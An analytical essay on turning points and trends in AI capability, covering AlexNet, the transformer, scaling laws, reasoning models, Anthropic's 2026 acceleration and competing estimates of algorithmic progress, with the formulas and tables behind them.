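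Progress also sped up after AlexNet. The winners' error rates fell to 11.7 per cent in 2013, 6.7 in 2014 and 3.6 in 2015. At the old rate, the contest would not have reached AlexNet's level until late 2015, when the actual winner made less than a quarter as many errors as AlexNet. So AlexNet brought both a sudden drop in errors and faster progress, and within three years the faster progress had contributed more than the initial drop.

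LeCun called the result an "unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision" at a conference that October. Most entrants in the 2013 contest used convolutional networks, and nearly all did in 2014. Specialists in speech recognition might have put the date earlier, since a Microsoft group had used deep networks in 2011 to cut errors on a standard test of telephone conversations by a third. For computer vision, though, the turning point is about as clear as any, and the break in the trend came from methods that specialists already knew, with hardly any changes.

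### The transformer and what would have happened without it

The transformer, by contrast, had a modest first result but enormous consequences. Translation researchers score systems by how far their output overlaps with human translations. The best published score on the usual English–German test, including systems that average several networks, rose from 23.0 in August 2015 to 26.4 in May 2017, or 1.9 points a year. The transformer scored 28.4 a month later, about one year ahead of the trend. The main machine-learning conference of 2017 accepted the transformer paper as a poster and gave its prizes to other papers. Language researchers moved to transformers after OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT in 2018, and vision researchers began to follow in 2020.

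Gwern argued in 2021 that small measured gains of this kind don't capture the transformer's importance. LSTMs seemed to stop benefiting from extra size at about 100 million weights, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion. Without the transformer, he thought, OpenAI would have put $10 million into a giant recurrent network, seen little return and given up, and the large models that Google, Facebook and several Chinese laboratories were building would not have existed either. He considered this close to an observed fact, because no improved recurrent network had appeared that could have continued the trend. Hardware would have kept improving in the meantime, so whoever eventually found the transformer could have scaled it up at once, and a longer delay would have meant a larger jump. On this view, the trend was smooth only because the transformer arrived at about the time recurrent networks stopped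 benefiting from extra size.

Gwern's quantitative evidence was mixed. A study of speech models had measured how fast the errors of LSTMs and transformers fall with computation. Gwern extrapolated loosely from it to the scale of GPT-3 and got an advantage of only about sixfold for the transformer. He took that as a lower bound because models already did nearly as well as possible on the speech task, which left little room for a difference to show.

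Christiano replied that nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, because it depends on what other researchers would have done. By 2017, translation systems routinely combined attention with LSTMs. Gwern therefore has to specify whether, in his scenario, attention never caught on at all, or caught on without anyone thinking of letting the words of a text attend to one another. Christiano accepted that in some of these histories the consequences could be as large as Gwern said, but he found the histories implausible. He also doubted that the example would carry over to AGI. For a new design to cause a sudden leap, researchers must already be using far more computation than the old design can benefit from, and he expected that to become rarer as a field grows and more people look for improvements.

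The literature of early 2017 supports Christiano on the main point. Self-attention had been published, one model had already done without recurrence on a smaller problem, and Facebook had just replaced recurrence with convolution in translation. Somebody would probably have tried the remaining step within a year or two. Recurrent models also turned out to scale further than seemed likely in 2021. A 2023 version of RWKV, a recurrent language model, had 14 billion weights, over a hundred times Gwern's limit. But its developers borrowed freely from the transformer, and Gwern had made the same point about other simplified designs, whose inventors started from a transformer and looked for parts to remove. A long stagnation without the transformer therefore seems unlikely, but a pause of a year or two followed by a steep catch-up seems plausible, and would have looked like a break in the trend.

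### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of how a language model's prediction error falls as developers increase its size, its data and the computation spent on training. The error followed a power law in computation, C:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Using ten times the computation reduces the error by about 11 per cent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Researchers at Baidu had found similar power laws in 2017, so even this was not wholly new. With the formula, a company could estimate the return on a very expensive model before paying for it. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had ten times as many weights as the largest earlier language model, but its design was nearly the same as GPT-2's.

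Whether GPT-3 was a jump depends on the test. Its prediction error was close to the power law. Given a few examples in the prompt, it raised the record on a test of guessing the last word of a passage from 68 to 86 per cent. On a broad set of language-understanding tasks, it scored well below smaller models trained specifically on those tasks. The reviewers of that year's main conference gave the paper one of their three top awards. But few laboratories could afford to follow it up, and most comparable models date from late 2021 and 2022.

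Of the five, ChatGPT added the least to what AI could do. It was a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained for conversation using human preferences, a method it had already applied to InstructGPT in January 2022. Epoch AI's dataset, which combines many benchmarks into one score, lists GPT-3.5 at 118.6 and dates it to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT launched. No dated model in the dataset scores higher until GPT-4, at 125.8, in March 2023. ChatGPT therefore launched during a year without a new record, though scores from that period are uncertain by ten points or more.

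In January 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that ChatGPT was not particularly innovative, which was a fair judgement of its methods. But one bank estimated that about a hundred million people were already using it, and within months companies and universities moved staff and money to language models. A product that is only a small advance in capability can still lead to a turning point in attention and investment. That turning point can affect when AGI arrives, because the investment pays for experiments.

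### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. Chain-of-thought reasoning and reinforcement learning were already in the literature, and a 2022 method called STaR had trained a model on whichever of its own chains of reasoning led to right answers. OpenAI's contribution was to take these methods further. DeepSeek published its own procedure in January 2025, and it was surprisingly simple. DeepSeek gave a pretrained model problems with checkable answers and reinforced whatever reasoning got them right. On a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, this alone raised the model's score from 16 to 71 per cent.

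The effect on capability in general was more gradual. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. To calculate it, Epoch treats the score of a model m on a benchmark b as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the results together. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch can compare two models even if they were never run on the same benchmark.

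Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the ten non-reasoning models that set a record from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the thirteen reasoning models that did so from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. After one year, the difference in slope is worth

14 − 6 = 8 points, or 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.3 years of progress at the slower rate

This is a change of slope rather than a jump, which would have put all the gain into one release and then left the lead constant. The 8 points built up over a series of releases, and the same difference in slope adds up to 16 points after two years. After o1, released in December 2024, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points.

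There was also a smaller jump. The two lines are already 4.7 points apart on the day the first reasoning models appeared, so the full lead after t years is about 4.7 + 8t points. After one year, the lead is 12.7 points, or roughly two years of progress at the slower rate of 6 points a year. Individual model scores also show the jump. o1-mini scored 136.6, twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the previous record of 130. At the slower rate, that gain would have taken 1.1 years, so o1-mini reached its score about ten months early.

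The slower line is partly hypothetical because Epoch counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model. Nobody knows how well non-reasoning models would have done in 2026 if companies had kept investing in them. The faster line may not last. It had reached 165 by the start of September 2026, while the record was still 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June. That is within the range Epoch expected for the next model, so it is not yet evidence of a slowdown.

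In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures to test whether the acceleration was real or just one of many ways to fit noisy data. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early data, recorded how badly it missed the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the exercise. It also selected the data in four different ways and checked whether leaving out any single model changed which curve predicted best. Progress accelerated on the Capabilities Index, on an index of mathematics tests, and on METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), but not on WeirdML V2, a set of programming problems.

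On the three measures that accelerated, several continuously accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the pair of straight lines that fit best. The study is therefore good evidence that progress on these measures sped up, but weak evidence that it switched once to a faster constant rate. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the study might have missed a real acceleration on that measure.

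Dating the change is harder than detecting it. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that progress on the Capabilities Index became 90 per cent faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It also found a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The April date may be an artefact of fitting a bent line to data that also contain a jump, since the line has to steepen before the jump to meet the higher scores after it. Reasoning models may also account for only part of the acceleration. Over the same few months, developers did more reinforcement learning and let models use more computation on each answer, and benchmark scores alone can't separate the effects.

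The recombination seems to have been unusually cheap. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the same measurements, considers what would happen if time horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years. They would grow about 116-fold, compared with roughly 12-fold at the earlier pace of three- to fourfold growth a year. This tenfold difference equals about two extra years of normal progress, although spending on computation had not grown any faster than before. Apparently, rearranging old methods can produce the kind of gain that people expect from a discovery.

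Hardly anyone noticed the acceleration as it began. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in early 2024 people were saying pretraining had hit a wall. Industry researchers caught on quickly after o1 came out. Google and DeepSeek had reasoning models by January 2025, and Anthropic had one by February.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the pace at Anthropic

Claude Mythos Preview put Anthropic about four months ahead of its own trend in April 2026. Anthropic measured this on its own version of the Capabilities Index, and its estimate of how much progress had sped up depended heavily on when it assumed the faster trend began. If the trend began with Opus 4.5, progress had become 1.9 times as fast. If it began with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos, progress had become 4.3 times as fast, but that figure depends on a single new model, so it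 measures a jump rather than a sustained change in pace.

The jump may not exist on Epoch's index. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports outside estimates that put Mythos at about 161 or a little lower, close to the existing trend for reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 sixteen days later. Todd suspects that the two indexes differ because Anthropic's contains more programming and more long tasks that a model does by itself. He thinks those skills matter more for automating AI research, so he would watch Anthropic's index.

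He considers four explanations for the apparent jump and favours the more mundane ones. Mythos may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have been catching up, since it had been behind on the index. Anthropic may also have used an unusual amount of computation. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times the size, and no company can repeat such an increase every two months. He thinks it less likely that Mythos had learned general skills for long tasks, or that AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster.

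Epoch's scores suggest that Anthropic was catching up. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the trend line for record-setting models. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it. Anthropic's best score had risen by 12.5 points in a little over six months, while the line rose by 7.6. More than a third of Anthropic's gain therefore came from catching up with its competitors, and that part is not evidence of how fast the field was advancing.

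Catching up can't explain an acceleration that continues after a company has reached the front, and by November there was evidence of one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as in the nineteen months before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Those nineteen months already include the first reasoning models, so this would be a second acceleration on top of the one in 2024.

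The new data also count against a single jump in the rate of improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing one step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. That reading no longer fit once METR added models that Anthropic had not released, and the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9.

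Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored lower than they deserved, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look less impressive by comparison. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers.

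METR's confidence that faster growth in computation was not the cause applies only to *training*. Companies also use computation for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's attribution of about 80 per cent to AI leaves this out. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computation for testing their ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

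software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experimental computation)^0.45

If labour and computation both double, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would multiply progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so labour accounts for about 46 per cent of the increase. Tadepalli also puts AI's share at under half. This division is somewhat arbitrary, though. If Anthropic bought the extra computation because its models made the purchase worthwhile, AI was indirectly responsible for the progress from computation too.

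If AI did cause most of the acceleration, it must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training computation. Suppose algorithms used to supply two units of growth a year and computation one. To double the total from three to six while computation still supplies one, algorithms must supply five, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If the two used to contribute equally, the factor is 3. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, labour must grow by the square of the factor. Allowing for uncertainty in the factor, Cotra calculates that labour must grow to between four and nine times its previous level. She settles on a very uncertain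 figure of about ten because researchers find the easier ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

Todd, writing some months before METR's assessment, cited an estimate by Greenblatt that AI had made Anthropic's researchers only 1.6 times as productive, enough to speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. Either AI's help has grown extraordinarily fast since then or at least one of these figures is badly wrong. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement. Lorica adds that factors other than AI probably played a larger role when the acceleration began in late 2025. The acceleration is therefore an odd turning point, because no single release or idea marks its date and its cause may have changed along the way. It was recognized quickly, though, with AP (2026) reporting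 METR's finding on the day of publication.

### A scale without equal steps

All these rates depend on the assumption that a point on the index means the same amount of capability wherever it occurs, which Gregory Lewis denies. On Epoch's scale, if a benchmark has α = 1, moving from 27 to 50 per cent counts as the same gain as moving from 50 to 73. But the two gains are equal only because of the choice of σ, and other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because psychologists defined the scale that way.

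METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, but treating capability as proportional to minutes leads to absurd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. On that assumption, the 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is an ordinary step of just over one doubling. Neither scale is better justified as a measure of capability itself.

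Lewis also offers a specific explanation for the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the index doesn't correct for this perfectly, steady progress will appear to speed up as models move from the old tests to the new. METR's tasks are similarly divided between short single actions and long tasks made up of many, and an improvement that looks small on the short tasks can look large on the long ones. If a model's success rate on single actions rises from 98 to 99 per cent, its success rate on a task that needs fifty such actions in a row rises from 36 to 61 per cent.

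If Lewis is right, the three measures that accelerated in Epoch's study are not independent evidence, because they may share the same fault. He would expect no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, and Epoch found none. He calls his case far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks might separate models more sharply while the index handles this correctly, in which case the acceleration would be real. His explanation also doesn't easily account for the mathematics contest, where DeepSeek's model improved from 16 to 71 per cent on an unchanged test, though the contest measures only one narrow skill.

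The objection is most serious for claims about rates. "Fourteen points a year against six" and "twice as fast" both assume that equal steps on the scale represent equal improvements. So does the distinction between a jump and a change of slope, because stretching part of the scale can turn one into the other. The objection also applies to AlexNet, whose error rates are real quantities but don't establish whether going from 26 to 16 per cent is a bigger improvement in vision than going from 16 to 6.

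Changing the spacing between scores mostly leaves the order of the models intact, since a model that scores higher across many benchmarks is probably better. It also doesn't affect comparisons of when two kinds of system reached the same level. GPT-4.5, the last non-reasoning model to set a record for its kind, scored 137.6 in February 2025. o1-mini, by most accounts a much smaller model, had scored 136.6 five and a half months earlier. Different spacing would not remove that lead in time, although a biased choice of benchmarks could. Nor would it change AlexNet's victory over every rival in the same contest, on the same pictures.

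Computation also has a true zero and equal steps, so a new method that reaches a given score with a tenth of the computation is ten times as efficient, whatever the score means. Lewis accepts such comparisons as measures of efficiency but warns that a model ten times as efficient is not necessarily ten times as capable. Researchers can also make these comparisons in a controlled experiment, by training the same model with and without an innovation and measuring how much computation each version uses.

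## Experiments on how much each innovation contributed

Experiments have accounted for only a small part of the estimated gains from better algorithms. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published models and estimated that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given prediction error by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If known inventions were responsible, removing them should undo most of that reduction. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reversed the main inventions in a small transformer, going back as far as an LSTM, and found that the computation needed rose less than tenfold in total.

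For inventions that are hard to test on small networks, Gundlach and colleagues took rough factors from other people's work: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied by their own figure of 7.9, these give about 76, which is still 290 times too small to explain the total gain. They think the remaining factor comes from inventions that become more valuable as computation grows, so small experiments miss most of their effect.

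### Why a gain can grow with computation

Researchers usually give a method's compute-equivalent gain as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function, f(C), where C is the number of arithmetic operations the old method uses in training. The new method gets the same result with C/f(C) operations.

Suppose that each method's loss follows a power law. (The loss is the average prediction error per token. Gundlach and colleagues first subtract 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable.)

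old loss = aC^(−α)

new loss = bC^(−β)

The new method matches the old one when it uses C/f operations, so

aC^(−α) = b(C/f)^(−β)

Rearranging gives C/f = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β), and therefore

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's exponent is even slightly larger, the gain keeps growing for as long as the power laws hold. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so C is raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9.

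### Small networks

The first experiments used a transformer with 3.6 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, retuned the learning rate (the size of each step in gradient descent), and recorded how much more computation the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
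|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer | Normalizing after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

The separate gains did not multiply. Multiplying the individual results for everything that changed between the LSTM and the modern transformer predicts a gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. For the changes made to the transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so testing old parts this way would exaggerate how much each new part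 had contributed.

These combined figures are a little uncertain. They come from curves fitted to many training runs, and single runs give 5.9 instead of 7.9 and 2.7 instead of 1.33. With either set of figures, experiments on individual methods overstate the methods' combined effect.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained three families of networks, each in a range of sizes. The modern transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The "Retro Transformers" had the same range of sizes as the modern ones but used the older activation units, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The researchers trained all three families on the same collection of web pages, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics processors.

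The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The Retro Transformer's scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so the later improvements helped by about the same factor at every size. Changing the optimizer also made little difference to the exponent. Of the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested by experiment, only the transformer itself gave a gain that clearly depended on scale.

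### From small networks to 2023

The researchers also calculated a second scale-dependent gain, which came from a better way of dividing computation between network size and training text. A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a large network on a little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra computation into size, so that a developer with ten times the computation would use about 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind group found that weights and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

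The error in the 2020 recipe wasted little computation in small training runs. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla's balance saves about 7 per cent of the computation at 10^18 operations. The gain rises to 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 operations and about 18-fold at 10^24.

Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 operations as the training budget of a typical notable model in 2023, although the largest models of that year used far more. By a rough calculation from their published curves, a Retro Transformer with that budget reaches a loss of about 0.81 above the unavoidable 1.9, and an LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations to match it, or 1,400 times as many. Using unrounded figures, Gundlach and colleagues get 1,309. They split this into a factor of 352 for moving from the LSTM to an early transformer trained by the 2020 recipe and a factor of 3.7 for correcting the recipe.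 Everything else, including mixture of experts, contributes a further factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360.

Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms, which add:

| Change | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
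| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed progress. Most of the puzzle disappears, since 3,360 is only 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data or many minor inventions could explain the remaining difference, if there is one. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that 22,000 is about ten times too high, because models with better algorithms also tended to use more computation.

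### How much the extrapolation can bear

No experiment has come near the scale at which these factors apply. The largest transformer in the study used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, and the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. The LSTM's curve has to be extrapolated much further, from about 10^17 operations to 1.8 × 10^25. Nobody has trained an LSTM with close to that much computation, and it's unlikely that anyone will.

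Small errors in the exponents have huge effects over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25 per cent in each direction. When they kept the curve fixed at 10^16 operations, where they had measurements, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and left the rest of the formula alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though this version contradicts their measurements at small scale. The shares varied less than the total, and the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the progress in every case. So the figure of 3,360 deserves little confidence, but the claim that one or two changes dominated is fairly robust, provided the LSTM's curve really is less steep.

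The measured gap between LSTMs and transformers depends partly on how well the researchers trained the LSTM. They used a single layer, following good practice from 2017, and checked that two layers did worse at every size. But there is very little research on how best to scale up an LSTM, whereas the field spent years working this out for transformers. The researchers acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope of the LSTM's scaling curve. In a similar earlier case, researchers found that plain gradient descent could train transformers nearly as well as Adam with the right batch size.

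Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with a plain LSTM, which probably exaggerates the transformer's contribution. They put its advantage at about 77-fold for the amounts of computation common in 2017, or roughly four years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues reported in 2024. Translation researchers saw a much smaller gain when the transformer appeared, because they had been combining LSTMs with attention since 2014 and their systems already had part of the 77-fold improvement. If the experiment had used an LSTM with attention, some of the credit would have gone to the 2014 papers. On the other hand, the networks in the study read only 128 tokens at a time, so the results leave out most of any advantage the transformer has on long texts.

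The estimated gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. If the transformer uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the LSTM needs 1,400 times more to match it. If the LSTM uses that amount, the same two curves imply that the transformer needs only about 230 times less. Both figures are correct, so a sixfold discrepancy between two estimates of algorithmic progress may reflect only this choice.

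### One large change or many small ones

Genewein and colleagues give nearly the opposite account in Google DeepMind's report on AI beyond the human level. They write that efficiency improvements come largely from many incremental changes, not from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. They support this with a single citation, but they also discuss a wider range of evidence, including image recognition, where the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, mostly before transformers had any role in vision.

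For language models since 2018, the incremental account is almost true by definition. All the leading models were transformers, so the transformer can't explain why one was more efficient than another. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. If a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year and only increases the computation, its algorithms appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM. Measured against an ordinary transformer, they show no improvement because they remain twice as efficient throughout.

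The same effect may also be present in historical estimates. The computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, and each increase raised the benefit of having switched from LSTMs to transformers. A statistical model that attributes to algorithms whatever progress the growth in computation doesn't explain will show steady algorithmic progress, even if the only important discovery happened in 2017. Steady progress in these estimates is therefore poor evidence that it came from many small inventions.

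Still, Gundlach and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. Only one of their two scale-dependent gains came from a new architecture, the transformer, and it was mostly a recombination of published methods. The other came from correcting how developers divided their compute budgets. Even if a few innovations contribute most of the progress, the next large one could combine methods that have already been published.

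### Faster estimates and what they count

More recent estimates of algorithmic progress are mostly higher, largely because they count more kinds of improvement as algorithmic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It measured how well finished models do on tests, so improvements in data and in training after pretraining count too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a guess in 2025 based on what he called "compute multipliers" found inside companies. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined how quickly the computation needed to match an earlier model's capability has fallen.

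Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that most such figures are misleading. His estimate is much lower and covers only the core learning method, which includes the architecture, the optimizer and how text is split into tokens.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction error relative to an LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
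| Byrnes | Core learning methods since the transformer | About 1.3 |
| Amodei | Improvements found inside companies, 2025 | About 4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | About 6 |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models' scores | 16 to 60 |

Over seven years, a 1.3-fold annual gain compounds to about 6-fold, and a 6-fold annual gain compounds to about 280,000-fold. These totals are too far apart to reconcile by averaging.

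Scher's range is the easiest to misread, because a company that catches up has advantages the first company lacked. It knows the target is reachable, it can aim at existing benchmarks, and it can train a small model on text written by a large one. The small model then looks extremely efficient because its training budget doesn't include the large one's. Rapid catch-up shows that capabilities spread quickly once somebody has reached them, but it doesn't mean the leading companies are improving their own methods by the same factor.

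Byrnes divides what people call algorithmic progress into five kinds. The first is improvement to the core learning method, which he thinks has contributed less than a tenfold improvement since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The second is a group of methods that made it practical to process long texts, which he considers very important but can't quantify. The third is adapting software to particular chips. The gains can be large, but they are limited because software can't use more than 100 per cent of a chip's capacity. The fourth is better data, including text from paid experts and stronger models. The fifth consists of changes that give models new abilities, such as learning from human preferences, long reasoning and handling images, and these don't fit on a scale of efficiency.

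He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and the share falls to 40 per cent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. When its engineers bring the share back to 60 per cent, they have improved the software by a factor of 1.5, but the only net change is that the company has more chips. Multiplying the growth in chips by that 1.5 therefore overstates the total gain.

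As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, where GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (software tuning) × 8 (better data) = 600

This shows that his account is possible, but he chose the factors to fit the total, and other choices would fit as well. His numbers are therefore less valuable than the distinctions he draws. He says he has never trained an LLM. He also has a stake in the answer, since he expects a future kind of AI to reach its full efficiency soon after its discovery, and that would be more plausible if LLMs had quickly come close to their own maximum efficiency.

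The problem of scale may affect companies' estimates less than historians'. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how a company probably measures its own progress. In 2025 the company trains a model with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25, and its engineers calculate that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. The gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3. To find out how much the new methods would have helped without the extra computation, the company should use them to train a model on the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5.

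The difference matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms much faster than anyone can build chips. Computation would then stay nearly fixed, and methods whose benefit depends on scale would stop gaining value. Davidson thinks these forecasts need only a small correction because companies compare methods only a few months or a year apart. The exponents Gundlach and colleagues measured support him, at least for the kinds of methods they tested. Between their older and modern transformers, tripling the computation would increase the measured gain by only about 5 per cent. The large distortions come from comparing today's models with an LSTM.

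### Progress that prediction error misses

Gundlach and colleagues measured only how well a model predicts text after pretraining. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that show how much this leaves out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared the pretraining loss of well-known models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, the comparison included these models from OpenAI:

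| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well but differ greatly in capability, mainly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores well below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 despite almost identical losses.

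An experiment that measured only loss would therefore show a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 for the reasoning models, which means no improvement. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their study excludes reasoning, and cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. That would exceed the 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction and everything in their "everything else" category. They attribute 72 per cent of progress in pretraining up to 2023 to the transformer, but its share of progress in capability up to 2026 must be smaller.

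Loss can also improve much faster than capability. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithmic form of the loss. This fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times and adds that measures of capability did not accelerate to match. More computation, better data or a new pretraining method could each have caused the change. Training on more code like OpenAI's might also explain part of it, since the test consists of OpenAI's own code. Outsiders still can't tell whether a break in methods was involved.

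Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outside estimates had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this limit covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models, such as Mythos, may have used more, since the claim is only about "most" models.

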